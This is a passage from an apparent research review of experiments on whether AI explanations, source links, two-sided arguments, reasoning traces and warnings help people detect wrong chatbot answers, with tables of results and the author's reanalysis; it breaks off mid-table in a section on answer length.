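Many experiments compare the same AI answer with and without an explanation. A bare answer is the extreme case of a short explanation, one of zero words, but this comparison tests more than length. Researchers can state the same claims in 90 words or 180, whereas adding an explanation to a bare answer always adds content. A bare answer may also look suspicious to people who are used to chatbots that give reasons. Readers could therefore respond strongly to having an explanation and hardly at all to its length, as Chen and colleagues' hiring managers did.

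Answers without explanations can also persuade people. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 Americans rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true) before and after advice from a simulated fact-checker. When the advice was only that a claim was likely to be true or false, more than half of people still moved their ratings towards it. Others also read a plausible or an implausible explanation. The type of advice made some difference, but often less than getting any advice at all. Experiments that compare answers with and without explanations measure what the explanation adds to the effect of the answer alone.

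### Early evidence on explanations and agreement

Several early studies found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people defer to it would have improved their decisions. For their own experiments, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a US law school admission test.

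Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and model confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentence that best supported the recommendation. For the law school questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences, written by a person. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and on beer reviews, for example, it was 89% with confidence alone and 88% when highlighted words were added.

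The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, participants were about 5% more accurate if they saw an explanation than if they saw only its confidence. Most people could have classified those reviews correctly without help, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less.

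Highlighting adds no text, so length can't explain the effect found with beer reviews. An explanation can apparently raise agreement just by drawing attention to the evidence for one side.

### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied written explanations from a chatbot. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9.

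One participant said that "the more explanation it [ChatGPT] can provide me about the answer", the more they could rely on it. Participants also looked for contradictions and sources. One answer, for instance, contained the contradictory claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted them twice. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts. Over both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases.

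The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had chosen the right one. ChatGPT wrote an explanation of up to 180 words for each right answer and each wrong one. The versions without an explanation kept only the sentence that gave the answer. Some answers also came with three links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each participant saw one answer for each of the eight combinations of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links.

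The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The values of *d′* (discrimination) and *c* (the tendency to accept or reject) are calculated from the two percentages.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
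| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations raised agreement by about 9 points when Theta was right and 7 when it was wrong, averaged over answers with and without links. They lowered *c* by about 0.25 with or without links, while *d′* rose slightly without links and fell slightly with them. Explanations therefore mostly made participants more willing to accept answers, with little change in how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants did this poorly throughout because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

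Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, adding links raised agreement by 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong. People clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. They answered 46% of questions correctly when there were no links, 49% when there were links but they didn't click, and 60% when they did. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The linked pages were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and bad sources would presumably help less.

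When answers had no links, explanations also raised participants' confidence in their own answers, from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. Participants who rejected Theta's answer were rating their confidence in the opposite one, so these ratings don't measure confidence in the AI's answer. With explanations, the share who wanted to ask a further question fell from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. Explanations may therefore discourage people from questioning wrong answers.

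Part of the effect may come from distrust of answers without explanations. In their comments, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Since everyone saw both kinds of answer, the one-sentence answers may have looked worse than they would have on their own.

### Why contradictions helped readers

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Another answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but its explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A third answer was that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but its explanation mentioned echidnas as another.

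People agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation. A consistent explanation raised agreement to 83.3%. When the explanation contradicted itself, agreement was 69.7%, close to the rate with no explanation.

These contradictions helped because readers could spot them without knowing the subject. Someone who doesn't know Brazil's population can still see that 213 million is about half of 430 million. Even so, roughly seven in ten people accepted answers that the accompanying text disproved.

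Like the errors that Friedman and colleagues planted, these contradictions may be easier to spot than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues generated the wrong explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, and it sometimes supplied correct facts that contradicted it. The contradictions appeared in only three questions and weren't randomly assigned, so people might have found those three wrong answers less believable even without the contradictions.

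### Misleading explanations of news headlines

Danry and colleagues tested explanations that argued for false conclusions. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. The statements were news headlines for some participants and trivia for others. The AI's verdict was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

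| Effect of a wrong verdict on belief (points on the 1 to 5 scale) | Verdict alone | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |
| False trivia | +1.19 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| True trivia | −2.57 | −0.28 (not significant) |

An explanation increased the influence of a wrong verdict by almost half for headlines, but by little or nothing for trivia. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake with trivia and will accept a verdict without reasons. But if the mere presence of an explanation were enough to change beliefs, it should have changed them for trivia too.

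The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid, depending on whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. An invalid explanation could be entirely true and still not support the verdict. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The misleading explanation said that the organisation had announced a bus tour with a different name, which doesn't show that the headline is true.

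People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the misleading explanation was invalid. For true headlines, the estimated difference was similar (0.31 points) but not statistically significant. Readers therefore seem to respond to what an explanation says as well as to its presence. The evidence is limited because there were only 28 headlines, each with one misleading explanation, so valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines. The researchers also classified some explanations generously. For a false headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it, they counted an explanation as valid although it mentioned only the offer to buy.

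Readers who can spot a gap in an argument may still miss a false premise. A valid argument built on invented facts can be highly persuasive, and readers who don't know the facts have no easy way to reject it. Yet people who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a misleading explanation.

Longer misleading explanations weren't more persuasive. Their word count had no detectable relation to belief in false headlines. For true headlines, each extra word was associated with 0.03 points more belief, so longer attempts to discredit true news worked less well. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data and didn't vary length experimentally, so it is only tentative evidence that extra words can reveal a weak argument.

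### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, examined which flaws people notice in an AI's reasoning. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or flawed by a missing important step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether it contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

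| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People usually noticed contradictions and invented details, which they could check against the text or the picture, but they usually overlooked missing steps, which left nothing on the page to notice. Some may have thought a missing step too obvious to state.

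Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning. But agreement may also have made people less inclined to look for errors. Some people evidently treated a verdict they disliked as proof of bad reasoning. Even when the reasoning was sound, 27% of participants reported an error if the verdict differed from the one in the dataset, compared with 4% if it matched.

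The researchers also changed how confident the reasoning sounded by swapping words such as "might" and "clearly". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average, so length can't explain any difference in how people responded to them. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, but agreement and trust barely changed.

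Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes people scrutinise reasoning less. However, a poorer ability to tell flawed reasoning from sound may not explain the whole effect. The error-reporting rates for the three wordings average about 46%, close to the 48% average across all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% average for the flawed kinds. The rates for the wordings therefore seem to include false alarms about sound reasoning. If confident wording also reduced these false alarms, people may simply have become less willing to report errors of any kind.

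The researchers checked length only between wordings, not between flaws. Leaving out a step shortens the text, so the results for missing steps could be due to the missing step, the shorter length, or both. Participants also had to look for an error before they rated their agreement. Someone asking a chatbot about a lease isn't told to look for errors and would probably notice fewer flaws.

### When readers could open the evidence

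Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no clear effect of explanations on reliance or confidence in *Show me the evidence*. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict and stated certainty, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty. Sun's University of Copenhagen dissertation, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the same experiment.

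The texts differed in length. For a claim about wind turbines, the explanation of the verdict was about 175 words long, while the verdict without an explanation was a single sentence of 13 words. All participants could also open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
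| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| *d′*, calculated from these rates | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 5.78 | 5.78 |

All three groups were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one. Explaining the verdict slightly raised both rates, as an acceptance shift would, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The study had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects, but could have missed a smaller one.

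Participants rated confidence in their own decision, so the similar ratings don't show that explanations leave confidence in an AI answer unchanged. Someone who rejected a wrong verdict could be very sure about doing so. This may be why confidence was only slightly higher when the AI was right (about 5.8) than when it was wrong (5.7), even though participants' choices differed so much between the two cases. Participants who chose more research also didn't necessarily think the verdict was wrong.

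Warren and colleagues think access to the documents prevented overreliance. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of cases. The documents opened in the same window, and the task was to decide whether a verdict was ready to publish, so checking was easy and expected. The experiment had no group without the documents, so it can't confirm that access to them prevented overreliance.

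In the two groups that saw explanations, 55% and 57% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group that saw none. Yet all three groups discriminated about equally well. The explanations quoted and discussed the documents, so readers may have gotten some of the same information from them with less effort.

### When explanations inform as well as persuade

Explanations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if explanations of wrong answers differ from those of right ones in ways readers can detect. Otherwise, they can at most change how often people accept answers, whether right or wrong. The easier an explanation's faults would be to see, the more a reader should learn from finding none.

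Error reports from Park and colleagues' experiment give a rough illustration. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, its right answers always come with sound reasoning, and its wrong answers always come with one kind of flaw. Suppose also that readers report errors as often as participants did in that experiment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an answer is right:

| Explanations of wrong answers | If the reader sees an error | If the reader sees none |
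|---|---|---|
| Contain a contradiction | 34% | 86% |
| Leave out a step | 48% | 76% |
| Look just like those of right answers | 70% | 70% |

Readers who look for contradictions in an explanation and find none have good reason to become more confident. A fluent explanation may also raise their confidence in the case in the last row, where finding no fault gives them no good reason for it. Most of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were of this last kind for people who didn't know the facts, and those explanations increased overreliance.

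Readers can also check an explanation against something outside it, such as a document, a picture or their own knowledge. This is easier when the explanation points to a specific passage. For example, a tenant can't easily check a chatbot's paragraph about one owner's power to sign for another. But if the chatbot quotes a clause in the lease that requires both owners' signatures, the tenant can look for it in their own copy.

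## Explanation designs meant to help users detect wrong answers

A chatbot that quotes a clause from the lease gives the tenant something to look up. Researchers have tried several other ways to help people notice wrong answers. Some explanations argue both sides, and some break the reasoning into steps that readers can check one at a time. Other systems add a warning or hold back the answer so that people think before accepting it. Most of these designs also change the amount of text people see, usually increasing it.

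### Making answers cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, even if the drawing doesn't reflect how the AI found the route.

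Most explanations don't let a reader check the answer without doing the whole task themselves. Suppose an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that praise the special effects. The highlights make the answer look reasonable, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A reader would have to read the whole review to find that out.

A longer explanation is sometimes easier to check. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI is asked which is nearest. Drawing only the route to the exit it recommends doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this drawing wouldn't help people much, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would.

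Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five cases, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, people working with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but showing the AI's recommendation and confidence score without the explanation worked just as well. Fok and Weld presumably knew each study's result when they decided whether its explanations were verifiable, so the table is not an independent test of the argument.

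A simple inequality, which is not theirs, shows what such a design has to achieve. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

$$k<(1-p)\,L$$

Here *k* is the cost of checking, *p* is the reader's confidence that the answer is right, and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong one. Suppose a mistake about the lease would cost the tenant £1,000 and a check would always reveal it. The check is worth up to £200 if the tenant is 80% confident in the answer, but only £100 at 90%. A design can encourage checking by lowering the cost of checking or the reader's confidence. A longer explanation that raises confidence without making the answer easier to check discourages checking.

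### Arguing both sides

Two-sided explanations give reasons for and against an answer and are meant to make readers less confident when they should be. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 125 high-school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers chose problems that would be too hard for most participants. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which writes out its intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four that were the model's own mistakes, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

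The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either a one-sided explanation, a two-sided explanation, the full reasoning trace, or a summary of the trace. The summary is closer to what users of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models usually see. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) | *d′* |
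|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 |

People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the full trace as with the two-sided explanation. Compared with no explanation, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided explanations persuaded people regardless of correctness.

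False trust, measured in the paper as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, followed a similar pattern. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. Yet according to the introduction, traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

Compared with the full trace, the two-sided explanation mainly made people accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, so which is better depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right 20% of the time, people with these acceptance rates would judge 56 of 100 answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 52 with full traces. If it were right 90% of the time, they would judge 66 correctly with two-sided explanations and 72 with full traces, but someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 correctly.

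All these comparisons are uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. The two-sided group accepted about seven fewer wrong answers than the group with no explanation. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. It would produce a difference in gaps at least as large as the one observed (20.8 against 6.2 points) about 14% of the time.

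On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, which put them in the tenant's position, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full trace, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 46.7% with no explanation. These groups are even smaller, so the slight advantage of the trace over the two-sided explanation could easily be due to chance.

The two-sided explanations may also have raised doubts that had little to do with the answer. In the printed example, R1 evaluated an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as treating an even function as odd, but none that R1 made. A model could write similar doubts about almost any answer, so they might make readers more cautious without showing them which answers to doubt.

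Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had tried a similar design with an older model, GPT-3.5. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. Each of five groups saw something different: the claim alone; ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search system; a one-sided explanation with a verdict; both the paragraphs and the explanation; or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

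GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly, separately for claims GPT-3.5 got right and claims it got wrong. It includes groups that didn't see GPT-3.5's verdicts.

| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
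| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. Showing both sides raised accuracy on those claims by 21 points but lowered it by 14 points on claims where the one-sided explanation was right. On these figures, the two-sided design improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time.

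Showing both sides also did little to improve discrimination. People who read one-sided explanations agreed with the verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong (*d′* = 0.74). People who read both sides and never saw the verdict agreed with it 73% and 44% of the time (*d′* = 0.76). They agreed less often whether the model was right or wrong, which is a downward acceptance shift. Each group had only 16 people, so a modest improvement in discrimination is still possible.

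Reading texts for and against a claim did help when GPT-3.5 argued one side badly. One true claim included the statement that Neptune has more than 13 moons, and GPT-3.5 argued against it by saying that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted this. In about 27% of the reasons that Si and colleagues analysed, people mentioned that both sides pointed to the same answer. In other cases GPT-3.5 made up facts to support the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. GPT-3.5 repeated this in the text in favour, but correctly ranked him fifth in the text against. Someone who doesn't follow baseball has no way to tell which is right. More capable models can probably argue more smoothly for a wrong answer, which would leave readers with fewer clues that it is wrong.

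### Giving readers something to check

The Wikipedia paragraphs in the same experiment let people look for evidence themselves. Those who read only the paragraphs were much less likely to be misled than those who read only a one-sided explanation, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim rather than 1.0. Overall accuracy was almost the same (73% and 74%), because correct explanations helped more than the paragraphs did.

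When a one-sided explanation was wrong, accuracy was only 43% with the paragraphs and 35% without them, a difference that could be chance. People spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently looked at the paragraphs. When they rejected a wrong explanation, they cited something in the paragraphs 64% of the time. Without the paragraphs, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (41%). Kim and colleagues' participants also used sources and contradictions to catch errors.

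People who saw the paragraphs were more confident in their judgements than people who saw only explanations, even when those judgements were wrong. Spending longer on a claim, or seeing a lot of material, may have made them feel they had checked it properly. The search system failed to retrieve some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and readers couldn't easily tell when evidence was missing.

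A system can save readers this work by telling them how well an answer is supported. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of responses to the same question. The better response drew on relevant documents. The worse one covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory, without sources. Workers chose the response they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with notes that listed sources, linked individual statements to sources, or pointed out missing aspects. They trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 of 300 with them.

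The notes were accurate by design, and one explicitly described a response as having "no traceable origin". A chatbot would have to detect such problems itself before it could warn users. Workers also saw each pair twice, which may have made them think they should change their minds. Six workers made 180 of the 300 judgements. Without notes, many workers had preferred the worse response because it was clearer or gave concrete examples, whether or not the examples were accurate.

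More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change what people do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, a tool that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims in research papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations don't reveal. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler tool that linked answers to passages in the papers.

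| Measure | Simpler tool | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |

PaperTrail lowered trust and was harder to use, but the differences in confidence and reliance weren't statistically significant. Reliance means how much of the draft participants kept. A score of 0.75 means they changed about a quarter of its words, ignoring common ones such as "the".

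This doesn't show that people overlooked errors, because someone who checks a draft and finds it sound will leave it alone and get the same score as someone who never checked. PaperTrail also analysed the answers participants got when they questioned the chatbot, not the draft they were editing. A participant could learn that an answer was unreliable and still not know which sentence of the draft to fix.

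Checking was slow too. New answers took about 90 seconds to appear, and participants had about 20 minutes for each task. One participant wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail may have made people want to check more without making checking quick enough.

### Making the steps easier to inspect

Readers can also look for mistakes in the model's reasoning, but this can be a lot of work. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a small reasoning model that wrote over 15,000 tokens on average for a maths question, which is very roughly 11,000 words, or three quarters of an hour's reading. They built a tool that groups a reasoning trace into phases, each with a short summary that readers can expand to see the original text. The 18 participants in their study understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort using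 the tool than reading the raw trace. The study did not test whether they could find errors in the reasoning.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested error detection in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They analysed data from 125 university students, who each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text, another moved through coloured text one step at a time, a third saw the reasoning as lines of simple code, and a fourth saw a diagram of boxes and arrows. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is ten six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In a diagram, arrows could lead from the number and size of the tiles to a width of 5 feet and a length of 10 feet, and then to an area of 50 square feet.

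| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both accuracy measures. Differences in time between individual formats weren't statistically significant, but the higher accuracy apparently didn't require more time.

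The first column is weak evidence that the interactive formats helped students tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The interactive formats may just have made students more suspicious. The second column is stronger evidence, because a suspicious student still has to work out which of four to seven steps is wrong. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, but they give separate figures for their comparisons between pairs of formats.

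These students could have solved the problems themselves, so they were more like a property lawyer reviewing a chatbot's answer than like the tenant. Putting each step in its own box makes it easy to see that 10 × 6 inches is 5 feet, but the tenant still wouldn't know whether one owner can sign for both.

### Making people think first

Some designs keep the explanation the same and try to change how people approach it. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by adding a delay or withholding the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld note that it can also take more time and effort and leave people less satisfied. They count as cognitive forcing designs that present evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Si and colleagues tested a similar design, which showed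 both sides without a verdict.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered two difficult questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They gave their own answer first, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again.

A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third saw advice with words highlighted in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. The fourth saw advice that only implied the answer, either by arguing for an option without naming it or by setting out a calculation without the last step.

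The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. Their main measure was a ratio:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of helpful advice that people followed}}{\text{share of unhelpful advice that people followed}}$$

A ratio of 1 means people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. Higher values are better, but caution alone can raise the ratio. If people follow 60% of helpful advice and 40% of unhelpful advice, the ratio is 1.5. If they become more cautious and follow 30% and 15%, it rises to 2.0, although *d′* is about 0.51 in both cases.

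On the law school questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. People who saw it followed more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement. Highlighting and implicit answers made people follow less of the unhelpful advice, but seemed to make them follow less of the helpful advice too. On the jar task, none of the designs improved the ratio.

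The disclaimer's success is surprising because it did not indicate which advice was wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question and check the advice against it, which they could do with a logic puzzle but not with a photograph of a jar. The result may also have been due to chance or to something particular to the two questions. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that appears on every answer, but the experiment was too short to test this.

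The other two designs had clearer drawbacks. People took significantly longer to work through implicit answers, and highlighting made them rate the advice less favourably. In some conditions, people's confidence in their own answers rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice about it.

Every participant, including those in the control group, answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment doesn't show what effect answering first has. Bo and colleagues used this procedure because they thought people who see advice straight away may put less effort into the question and rely too much on the AI. Even with this precaution, accuracy on the law school questions rose only from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the AI's.

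### Does cheaper checking explain the results?

Zhou and colleagues' experiment fits Fok and Weld's argument best. The formats contained the same reasoning, but students found more of the wrong steps when each step was easier to examine. The Wikipedia paragraphs partly fit the argument. People could use them to check a wrong verdict, but only slowly, and those who used them still misjudged nearly half of the claims with wrong verdicts.

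The disclaimer fits Fok and Weld's theory less well because it made nothing easier to verify. It could still encourage checking by lowering people's confidence, which is *p* in the inequality. A useful warning doesn't refute the theory, which is about explanations, but it does suggest that people sometimes could check an answer and only need a reason to do so.

If full reasoning traces do help people judge problems they can't solve, that is harder to explain, because few of those readers could have verified the mathematics. They may instead have noticed how the model worked through the problem. In the printed example, R1 checks whether a rule is always valid and then derives it again. A reader who can't follow the derivation can still see whether a model checks its work or keeps reversing its conclusions, and a summary may leave this out.

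The participants' ratings are weak evidence that this happens. Participants said whether each trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published figures imply that about 56% of the answers were wrong when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful. With only 200 judgements in total, this difference could easily be chance. The ratings were also a poor guide to where an explanation came from. People called the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and the real traces 57%, even though a different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards.

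PaperTrail shows how hard the theory is to test. The tool gave people precise evidence to check against, but their reliance didn't change. Fok and Weld could reply that checking still took too much effort, and the slow responses make this plausible. But if we attribute every failure to the effort of checking, no result could contradict the theory. A fair test would first measure how long people take to verify an answer with each design, then determine in a separate group whether the designs with the quickest checks lead to the best decisions.

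### Longer designs and text that nobody reads in full

Several of the more promising designs gave people more to read.

| Design | Effect on the amount of text |
|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation of exam problems | Up to 500 words, against 250 for a one-sided one |
| Full reasoning trace | Several times as long as its summary in the printed example |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | About 1,900 words for each claim |
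| PaperTrail | Adds matching and missing claims, with evidence, to each answer |
| Interactive maths solutions | The same reasoning in smaller pieces, plus a summary of the problem |
| Disclaimer | Adds 22 words |
| Implicit answer | Removes the conclusion and keeps the argument |

In the experiment with exam problems, the two designs that gave the best discrimination also allowed the most text. The benefit could therefore come from the extra length, the counterarguments and visible working, or both. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because longer explanations didn't improve discrimination in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. The full trace did do better than its summary, but the 6-point difference in the gap could easily be due to chance.

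Extra text can be useful even if people don't read all of it. At 240 words a minute, ten Wikipedia paragraphs would take almost eight minutes to read, but participants spent two and a half minutes on each claim. They must have skimmed for the relevant facts, and the website's highlighted keywords helped somewhat. When people skim, total length matters less than how quickly they can find the right sentence. A chatbot's three-paragraph explanation usually contains no independent evidence to find, because the same model wrote both the explanation and the answer.

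None of these experiments compared designs at equal length. To separate the effect of counterarguments from the effect of length, researchers could test one-sided and two-sided texts at two lengths. Two groups would read 250 words, either all in favour of an answer or split evenly between the two sides, and two other groups would read 500 words divided in the same ways. If readers of the two-sided texts were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at both lengths, the improvement could be attributed to the counterarguments.

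## What real answers and conversation logs show about length

Trusting a chatbot's three-paragraph answer more than its one-line answer makes sense for a tenant only if the chatbot's longer answers are more often right. AUC can also measure this, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is shorter than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC above 0.5 means wrong answers tend to be longer, so length is a warning sign, while an AUC below 0.5 means right answers tend to be longer.

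### Are longer answers more often right?

In radiology, length was almost useless as a clue to whether an answer was right. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models, from small open models to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 169 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with a report on the relevant medical evidence. The report made answers much longer, so the researchers compared right and wrong answers separately with and without it. The AUC figures below follow from their published effect sizes.

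| | Right answers (median tokens) | Wrong answers (median tokens) | AUC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 280 | 256 | 0.48 |
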